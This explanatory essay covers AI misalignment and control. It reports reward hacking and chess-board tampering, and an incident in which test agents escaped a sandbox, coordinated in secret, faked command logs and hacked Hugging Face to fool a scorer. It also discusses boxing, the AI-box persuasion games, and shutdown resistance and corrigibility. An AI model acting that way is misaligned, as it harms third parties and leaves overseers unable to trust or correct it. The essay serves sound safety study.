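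Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, found no new concerning alignment properties. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that had made it less certain.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

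Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic noticed the problem while assessing the Claude 4 models during training. Anthropic's remedy included training on new stories in which fictional AIs in similar situations refuse to do harm and explain why.

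The success of that remedy doesn't prove that the old stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might correct bad behaviour whatever its origin. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

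Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenes, each with a choice of two actions. In one scene, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenes, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

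| What the model read | Scenes matched by invented documents | Textbook scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the bad option half the time. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make a model worse, especially since the results on the textbook scenes did not change. The effects of removing discussion of AI and of adding good examples are much clearer, and both carried over to the textbook scenes. Training text about AI can evidently affect how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, as the imitation explanation implies.

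The results were more mixed after all four models went through the same training to be helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. But the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs now also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from Li and colleagues (2025), who found that a model with more early exposure to undesirable behaviour can be easier to correct later. Some other ways of adding stories about bad AIs did cause lasting harm.

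These models were too weak to use tools or carry out long plans, so the experiment measures only which action they choose in writing. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which is a likely source of bad habits that have little to do with stories about AI.

### Cheating on tasks

A model taking a programming test might find the answers in a hidden file and copy them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. METR (2025) found that models knew such cheating went against their users' intentions and did it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

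Some models cheat far more than others. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models played against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 8%. Models were especially likely to cheat when told that they could not win by normal play. Summerfield and colleagues object that some unexpected moves the study counted as cheating may just have been bad moves.

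Models seem to cheat in this way to complete the task, since the shortcut gets them a better result and nothing threatens their survival. This fits with the finding that they cheated more when honest play looked hopeless. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because o3 tampered with the board about nine times as often as DeepSeek-R1 in the same game. A habit rewarded in training could explain the gap, though cheating rates alone can't distinguish such a habit from a new calculation in each game that cheating will help.

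### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past the restraints of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had written a scenario to tempt them into attacking the company, so the incident avoids one of the main objections to the blackmail study. The agents also left an enormous record of what they wrote to themselves and to one another.

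When Hugging Face first described the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own and had been looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions.

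The ExploitGym test asks an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Some of these had no legitimate solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

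OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the agents' reasoning. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In the report, this is also the most common reason that agents gave for joining the attack, ahead of finding particular solutions or useful passwords.

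OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how the official story had changed since July, but in every version the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI names four patterns behind their conduct, none of which is a wish to survive or to be free: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and taking on one another's goals.

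The attack is strong evidence that an AI can do serious harm as a means to an ordinary task, without malice. It also shows how little an observer can predict from the task alone. Someone who knew the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to stop once they had the flag. Foreseeing the attack also required knowing what the agents wrongly believed.

### Habits and peer pressure

Wanting to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse to do this. But many of the volunteers were nearly out of time or believed that seeing a flag had already disqualified them, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

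OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training where they were allowed to work together, then carried the habit into tests where they were supposed to work alone. It also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the test. This is better evidence for trained habits than a comparison of cheating rates, because OpenAI could examine what happened during training. However, it has not shown that the attack required those rewards.

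The agents' conversations suggest that they could be persuaded, unlike a force of nature. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Recruiters urged agents to honour commitments and to think of the hundreds of others who would benefit. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. One proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as manipulation.

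People appealed to duty and fairness long before language models existed, and the agents presumably learned these appeals from human writing. Agents that found the board also often wrote with great excitement. None of this shows that they felt loyalty or joy, but the appeals seem to have affected what they did. An engineer who thought of the agents as a flood would have missed both the danger that they would persuade one another to carry out the attack and the chance that some would refuse.

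The agents' behaviour depended partly on the test setting, in which they were told to hack a program and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is difficult to reconcile with a fixed urge to break out. Simple obedience is also a poor explanation, because the agents attacked a real company as well as the test program, and METR found that they recognised this as outside their task.

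The main evidence for all of this is the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that motivated them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined and could redact what they published. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, although the fakes that METR found were small trials. The agents' reasoning about the fakes always concerned fooling the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

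### From current models to a superintelligence

The Hugging Face incident shows that an AI can break through a barrier without a survival instinct or a hatred of people. The agents involved were far short of superintelligence, and they did it for a test score. A superintelligence with a task and a similar disregard for limits would be more dangerous because it would be better at getting through barriers.

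A superintelligence would not necessarily have that disregard. Models can differ widely in how often they cheat at the same task, and Tice and colleagues greatly changed the choices of small models by making about 1% of their training data invented documents about well-behaved AIs. Such results are a reason to think that developers can influence a superintelligence's conduct, but a training method that works on a weak model may not work on a much stronger one. In particular, nobody knows whether good habits learned from such documents would survive prolonged reinforcement learning that rewarded bad ones.

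Good behaviour in tests will also become less informative if models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well in the tests it recognises and badly in the rest, while a safe model always behaves well. If the dangerous model recognises one test in ten, a single clean result cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by 90%. If it recognises 99 tests in 100, the same result cuts the odds by only 1%. A superintelligence would probably be closer to the second case unless its testers could make a test indistinguishable from real life.

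The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in one another's way, crashed their own machines and spent days preparing for a check that didn't exist. They also wrote down what they were doing as they went, which allowed investigators to work out their aim. A superintelligence that waited patiently for its chance might leave no comparable records.

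## Whether an isolated superintelligence would stay isolated

Operators who can't tell what a superintelligence is planning could still try to make its plans harmless by keeping it in a box. How well the box works depends on its channels, the routes by which the inside and the outside can affect each other. Suppose an AI runs on a sealed computer in a locked room and prints its answers for a single technician. The printer is the outgoing channel. The incoming channels are the technician's questions and any data the builders loaded before they closed the door.

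A successful box lets nothing out by a route its builders didn't intend, and ensures that whatever leaves by the intended route does no serious harm. It also has to let out something useful, or nobody will pay to run it. Thick walls help block the unintended routes, but they don't stop a technician from following harmful advice that came out by the intended one.

People who doubt that a box would hold a superintelligence base their case on what its owners would want from it, the weakness of human guards, a theorem about computer programs, and how AI companies behave.

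### Useful answers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal form of containment, which he called the "leakproof singularity" ("singularity" here means a runaway rise in machine intelligence). People would create AIs inside a simulated world whose laws prevented anything from getting out. The AIs could design cleverer successors there while people watched to see whether they were safe. But watching would let information out, because observers would learn from the simulation and might act on what they learned. Leaving it unobserved would prevent this leak but defeat the purpose of building it.

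Chalmers added that information must not leak in either. An AI that knew how people think could work out how to get them to let it out. Its builders should therefore tell it nothing about humans and remove any sign that somebody designed its world. He expected, however, that a sufficiently advanced AI would find signs they had missed.

Language models start from the opposite position because they learn from human writing. They can also learn about the box itself. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and taking steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is the kind of knowledge Chalmers wanted to withhold, though a system can know who runs its box without being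 able to get out.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point about usefulness to real hardware in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Computers buried in a dozen metres of concrete that nobody may approach would be safe, but they couldn't cure cancer. Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. To build something that no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, so the AI is in effect acting through her. She can be as suspicious as she likes and still not know what the finished machine will do.

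People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Someone who asks for two numbers that multiply to 8,051 and gets 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer, without trusting whoever found it. Similarly, a small program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. A gatekeeper who let out only answers that can be checked in this way would get some value from an isolated AI while trusting it very little.

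Most of what people want from a superintelligence is harder to check. A one-year trial of a new drug won't reveal what the drug does after twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares compare inspecting a superintelligence's invention to inspecting a machine from an alien civilisation that has a strong incentive to trick the inspectors. The argument from usefulness therefore rules out a box that is perfectly safe and does everything its owners want, but not one that answers a narrow range of checkable questions.

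Eric Drexler was more hopeful. He thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine the results of superhuman machines and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, within a few years of his own time, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

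However, Chalmers noted that the operators could slow the simulation down. A prisoner who thinks no faster than the guards loses the advantage it has in Vinge's story. Slowing the simulation would help less against a mind that was better as well as faster, and might not be enough to contain a superintelligence. Vinge made the same distinction between faster and better minds, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. By the same reasoning, speed alone might not be enough for a prisoner to escape.

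Tallinn gave Popular Science another prison image, comparing a confined superintelligence's position to "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". Both images use the human model, because the reader assumes the prisoner wants to leave. Tallinn's is mainly about understanding, since the prisoner would see faults that the builders could not. But this helps only if there is a fault within reach. A brilliant engineer without tools can be trapped in a collapsed mine, even though nobody designed it as a prison.

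### The AI-box experiment

If a person decides what leaves the box, the AI might try to change that person's mind. In 2002 some people told Yudkowsky that nothing an AI could type would make them release it, so he offered to play the AI against them, with the other player as gatekeeper. The two players met in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could firmly resolve in advance not to give in. Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean let him out in July, with $20 at stake.

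According to the 2002 page, if Yudkowsky had failed, he would have paid the gatekeeper. A footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes the bet from memory, with the gatekeeper standing to lose $20 and Yudkowsky nothing. In both versions, the gatekeeper in the $20 game would have been $20 better off refusing.

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story but may not offer money to the real person or threaten him. The gatekeeper must voluntarily decide to let the AI out, so tricking him into typing the words of release in answer to some other question doesn't count.

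The gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up. He can't consult real friends or stall by demanding something impossible to simulate. If he asks for a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player may say he has provided one, and both players then assume that it works. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist however he likes, including by giving bad arguments, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced.

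Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like what losing brought out in him. Gatekeepers released him in three of the five games he played.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won. The rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. He wanted to prevent sceptics from reading the winning argument and saying it would not have worked on them. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he did it "the hard way". The secrecy protects his point about overconfidence, but it also means nobody can check whether the arguments would work outside a game, or train gatekeepers to resist them.

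Five games are too few to support an estimate, and Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the games were a random sample, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, since Yudkowsky preferred opponents who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, though he suspected that the last three opponents were merely curious. A gatekeeper in the game also knows that nobody will die if he gives in, so he has much less reason to refuse than a real one would. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

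If the players reported honestly, the games undermine the belief that people who can't imagine what would persuade them are safe from persuasion. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) goes further, citing the experiment as showing that an AI limited to answering questions could still manipulate its keepers. That is plausible, but a few secret conversations between people can't establish it.

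A natural response is to add more gatekeepers, and Yudkowsky suggested testing this. As an invented example, suppose three gatekeepers decide independently and each has a 60% chance of giving in. The AI gets out 22% of the time if all three must agree to open the box, and 94% of the time if any one of them can open it alone. Even the 22% is optimistic, because an argument that persuades one careful person may well persuade others who think like him.

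Another response is to limit how much the AI can communicate. A channel that can carry any one of *N* messages has a capacity of log₂ *N* bits. A page of 2,000 characters, each chosen from 32 symbols, holds 10,000 bits, while a yes-or-no answer holds one. Yampolskiy has proposed restricting a boxed AI to yes-or-no answers. It would be hard for the AI to persuade anyone that way, but a single dishonest answer could still do great damage if the question was whether a reactor was safe to start.

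Armstrong has suggested time limits on conversations with an oracle and a ban on questions that might upend the world order. He has also suggested telling the oracle to keep certain stand-ins for human survival steady, such as the Dow Jones share index or the number of people crossing a street in Tokyo. But both numbers could stay steady while much else went wrong. All these restrictions probably make manipulation harder, but all except the extra gatekeepers also reduce what people can learn from the AI.

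### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues also prove that a perfect guard cannot exist. Such a guard would be a procedure that examines any program together with its input, blocks the program if running it would harm humans, and lets it run otherwise.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program reads its own text, it runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever, so the procedure is wrong in both cases.

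The proof about harm then takes four steps.

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer about whether running a program on an input would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever stops, carries out some definite harmful act.
3. Running *T* does no harm by itself, because *T* has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise does not.
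4. By examining HaltHarm, the Harm procedure would reveal whether *T* stops on *I*. It could do this for every *T* and *I*, which would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, Harm cannot exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To know whether this HaltHarm is dangerous, the guard would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

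Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can run and could take at least one action that harms humans. They conclude that no single procedure can solve the containment problem for such a machine.

The proof rules out a perfect way of deciding which programs to connect to the world, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would get out of a box. It doesn't depend on intelligence, and it applies equally to an ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous. Its third step even assumes that isolation works, in that a program cut off from the world does no harm.

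The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note, as one example, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. But a one-line program that accepts "swordfish" and rejects everything else clearly does.

Busy beavers, which Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss, are a better example. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple kind of computer that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but some sizes can be solved. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved, because people believed they would run for ever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with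 a computer-checked proof, which completed the five-state case.

A guard can also be safe without being perfect. If operators run a program only when somebody has supplied a correct proof that it is harmless, they will never run a harmful one. The theorem doesn't rule out this procedure, because it rejects many harmless programs that nobody has managed to prove safe. A time limit also helps. If HaltHarm may run for only a million steps, the guard can find out whether it would reach the harmful act by running *T* alone for a million steps.

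Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way would be useless, because it would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This objection is practical and not part of the theorem, but it has some force. Proving that a program is harmless requires a mathematical definition of harm to humans, which nobody has, and a large neural network is much harder to reason about than a train-scheduling program.

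Even so, operators who can't verify the AI may be able to verify some of what it produces. If a boxed AI writes a scheduling program, the operators can require a proof that the program never puts two trains on the same stretch of track, and run it only if the proof is valid. The proof wouldn't protect them from any harm they forgot to specify.

The conclusions in the 2021 paper are milder than its title. Its abstract says that "total containment" is impossible, whereas the first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), said that containment in general was impossible. In the 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could be used to judge whether a machine is harmful, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They also point out that people use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening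 one won't start a nuclear war. They acknowledge that computability theory can't settle whether people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

### Whether developers would use a box

Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate over how well a box would work has become largely irrelevant, because developers won't keep their AIs in one. Companies connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email and photographs, because an AI that can do more earns more. In 1993, Vinge predicted the same pressure. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

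The products of 2026 mostly support this. Neither Codex nor Moltbook, for example, resembles a sealed computer with a suspicious gatekeeper. Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes and repairs software, had more than two million weekly users by March. In January an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to read, and Meta now owns it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. It still gave some companies access so that they could scan critical software with the model. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards. The episode shows that competition does not always stop a developer from giving up revenue for the sake of caution, though the delay can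 be short.

Developers now isolate AI systems mainly during testing, and some test environments have failed to contain them. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face in July began with an escape from a test environment.

AISI also had an incident, in which agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. In October it described how it had since made its test environments more secure and what remained to be done. An agent that can reach real organisations from inside a test is not in the sealed box that Yudkowsky discussed in 2002. These failures are therefore better evidence about the boxes people build than about the best box they could build.

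AI systems are also getting better at the kinds of attack that a box has to withstand. In December, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs.

"They won't" is a prediction about what companies will choose, and governments or customers could change that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if one company did constrain its AI tightly, a more reckless company would end up in control of the future. This is a serious problem for a company acting alone, but it isn't specific to boxes. It applies to any safety measure that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, including the slow work of getting an AI's goals right. A rule that bound all the leading developers would largely solve it.

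### What a box is good for

Confinement that would fail against a superintelligence may still hold a weaker AI. Chalmers thought that confining a vastly superhuman AI to a virtual world was probably hopeless, and that it would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But he was more optimistic about confining the first systems to match or slightly exceed human intelligence, and thought that starting them in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies in our world. People could leave systems with bad properties there and loosen the confinement in stages for those that seemed trustworthy, allowing limited conversation first and access to the physical world later.

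An imperfect box can also delay an escape. Suppose a box has a 2% chance of failing in any month, a number invented for illustration. It would have a 78% chance of lasting a year, which might be long enough to study the AI inside or find a better way to control it. In practice, the monthly risk would change, falling as operators repaired faults and rising if the AI learned enough about its surroundings to find faults they had missed.

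Finally, a box can help people find faults before they cause harm. OpenClaw showed AISI that its precautions had not kept AISI's name secret, and the agent only worked out where it was. AISI also found cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations, which developers can now work on. This benefit shrinks as AIs get better at recognising tests.

The people running the box would also have to decide when good behaviour was enough to justify opening it. Yampolskiy argues that they should never let an AI out. This avoids the risk of trusting it too soon, but it requires the box to hold for as long as anyone runs the AI. A box with a 2% chance of failing each month would have about a 9% chance of lasting ten years.

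## Whether shutting down or restarting an AI would stop it

If a box fails to contain an AI, its operators can still try cutting the power. In a BBC lecture, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even then humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

People who doubt that switching an AI off and on again would control it make three claims, which are easy to run together.

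1. A restart brings back the same goals, because they lie in the AI's weights.
2. A restart does not undo effects or copies that are already outside.
3. An AI that plans ahead and foresees a shutdown has a reason to prevent it.

### What a restart leaves in place

Restarting an ordinary computer fixes many faults because it clears the working memory, where errors build up. Restarting a language model clears its working text but loads the same weights, so any tendency to cheat that it learned in training will remain. If the trouble came from something the model read during the job, such as the messages that recruited agents to attack Hugging Face, restarting without those messages may well remove it. Operators could also go back to weights saved before the harmful training, if they know when that training began.

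A model's output is partly random, so each restart gives the AI another chance to escape. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a way out on any run. If its operators restart it a hundred times, the chance that at least one run gets out is 63%, even though the AI keeps no memory from one run to the next. Restarting also has an advantage for operators who keep records, because they can replay the same saved state and study what goes wrong.

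A restart also doesn't affect anything the AI has already sent to other machines. If an agent rents a server on Monday and starts a copy of itself there, the copy will keep running even if operators restore the original from Sunday's save on Tuesday or shut it down permanently.

Neither of these claims requires an agent. If engineers refill a reservoir behind the same cracked dam, it will leak again, and putting out a fire in one house does not put out the fire next door. Preventing a shutdown is different because it requires planning. A fire can't act in advance to stop the fire brigade, but a planner like Omohundro's chess robot can act in advance to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a planner with a goal to achieve has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

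### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, quotes Turing's remark and examines when an AI would let people switch it off. A robot considering an action can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

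Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by waiting and not disabling the switch.

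Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a faultless human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice carries information about the action. The robot would have no such reason to leave itself exposed to a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

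The result is fragile if the robot is confident and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is now worth 9.7, and waiting for a faultless human is worth 9.9. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

9.9 − 10.1*e*.

Acting immediately is therefore better if the human errs more than about 2% of the time. The less certain robot in the first example would keep deferring until the human erred 43% of the time, and would then switch itself off rather than act.

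An AI should sometimes ignore its off switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off button. The worry is that a superintelligence might have similar grounds for discounting every adult's judgement.

Designers could make an AI defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. But an AI that has little idea what people want is bad at choosing what to propose, and this problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot in the first example could find out for itself whether the action was good, it would get the same 6 without the human, which is more than it would get by deferring to a human who sometimes errs. It might then disable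 the switch, investigate and decide alone. A superintelligence would probably have many sources of information besides humans.

The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of human preferences removes its incentive to obey. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to complain if it does something alarming. The AI is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and is willing to learn the answer. But it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is certain about its aim.

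### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it has to

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or switch it off;
- not deceive or manipulate its programmers;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report them;
- preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new AI that it builds.

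Soares and colleagues object to the obvious approach of penalising an AI for deception and for blocking the off switch, because the AI would then have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a design in which the AI has no incentive to resist in the first place.

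They test this on an AI with a shutdown button and two scoring rules. One rule rewards ordinary work until somebody presses the button. The other then takes over and rewards shutting down. It is hard to decide how large the reward for shutting down should be.

For example, an AI might expect a reward of 100 from its work if nobody presses its shutdown button and 40 if somebody does, with a 50% chance that somebody will press it. It can manipulate its operators to cut that chance to 10%, but the effort reduces the reward from its work to 90. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 if it leaves the operators alone and 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 if it manipulates them, so it manipulates them.

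Raising the reward to 160 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the operators alone is now worth 130, but giving up the same 10 to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 153. Soares and colleagues warn that such an AI might deliberately do harm to make people press the button. The AI gains nothing by interfering in either direction if the reward is exactly 100, but any other reward would give it a reason to interfere if it could do so without giving anything up.

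This balanced design makes the AI indifferent to the button, but an indifferent AI has no particular reason to keep the button working. The balance also has to hold as the AI's prospects change. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends the opposite approach of giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If such an AI ever worked out how to escape its operators' control, it would switch itself off. It might still manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein argues that this danger is less serious than it seems.

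### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) studies a narrower version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is easy to switch off because it doesn't know that people can do so and couldn't stop them. If an agent knows about the button and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down also depends on what it prefers.

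Thornley proves three theorems about such agents, under conditions that look innocuous. An agent that has a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. Agents also need patience for long projects, so making an agent more useful in this way makes it harder to switch off.

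The theorems assume that if an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, even a slight improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by training agents for which this is false. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. Such an agent has preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

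People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. An AI that wanted paperclips and had this kind of gap would prefer a five-year life with more paperclips to a five-year life with fewer, but it would not give up a single paperclip to live ten years instead of five. Thornley compares such an AI to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die.

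To produce such agents, the trainer gives an AI less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown, and hides its earlier choices from it, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random. According to *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence their shutdown, even in unfamiliar environments.

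One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might fill in the gaps to protect itself, and could regain a preference about shutdown by doing so. Thornley replies that the agent could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs to know whether an AI can learn to do it.

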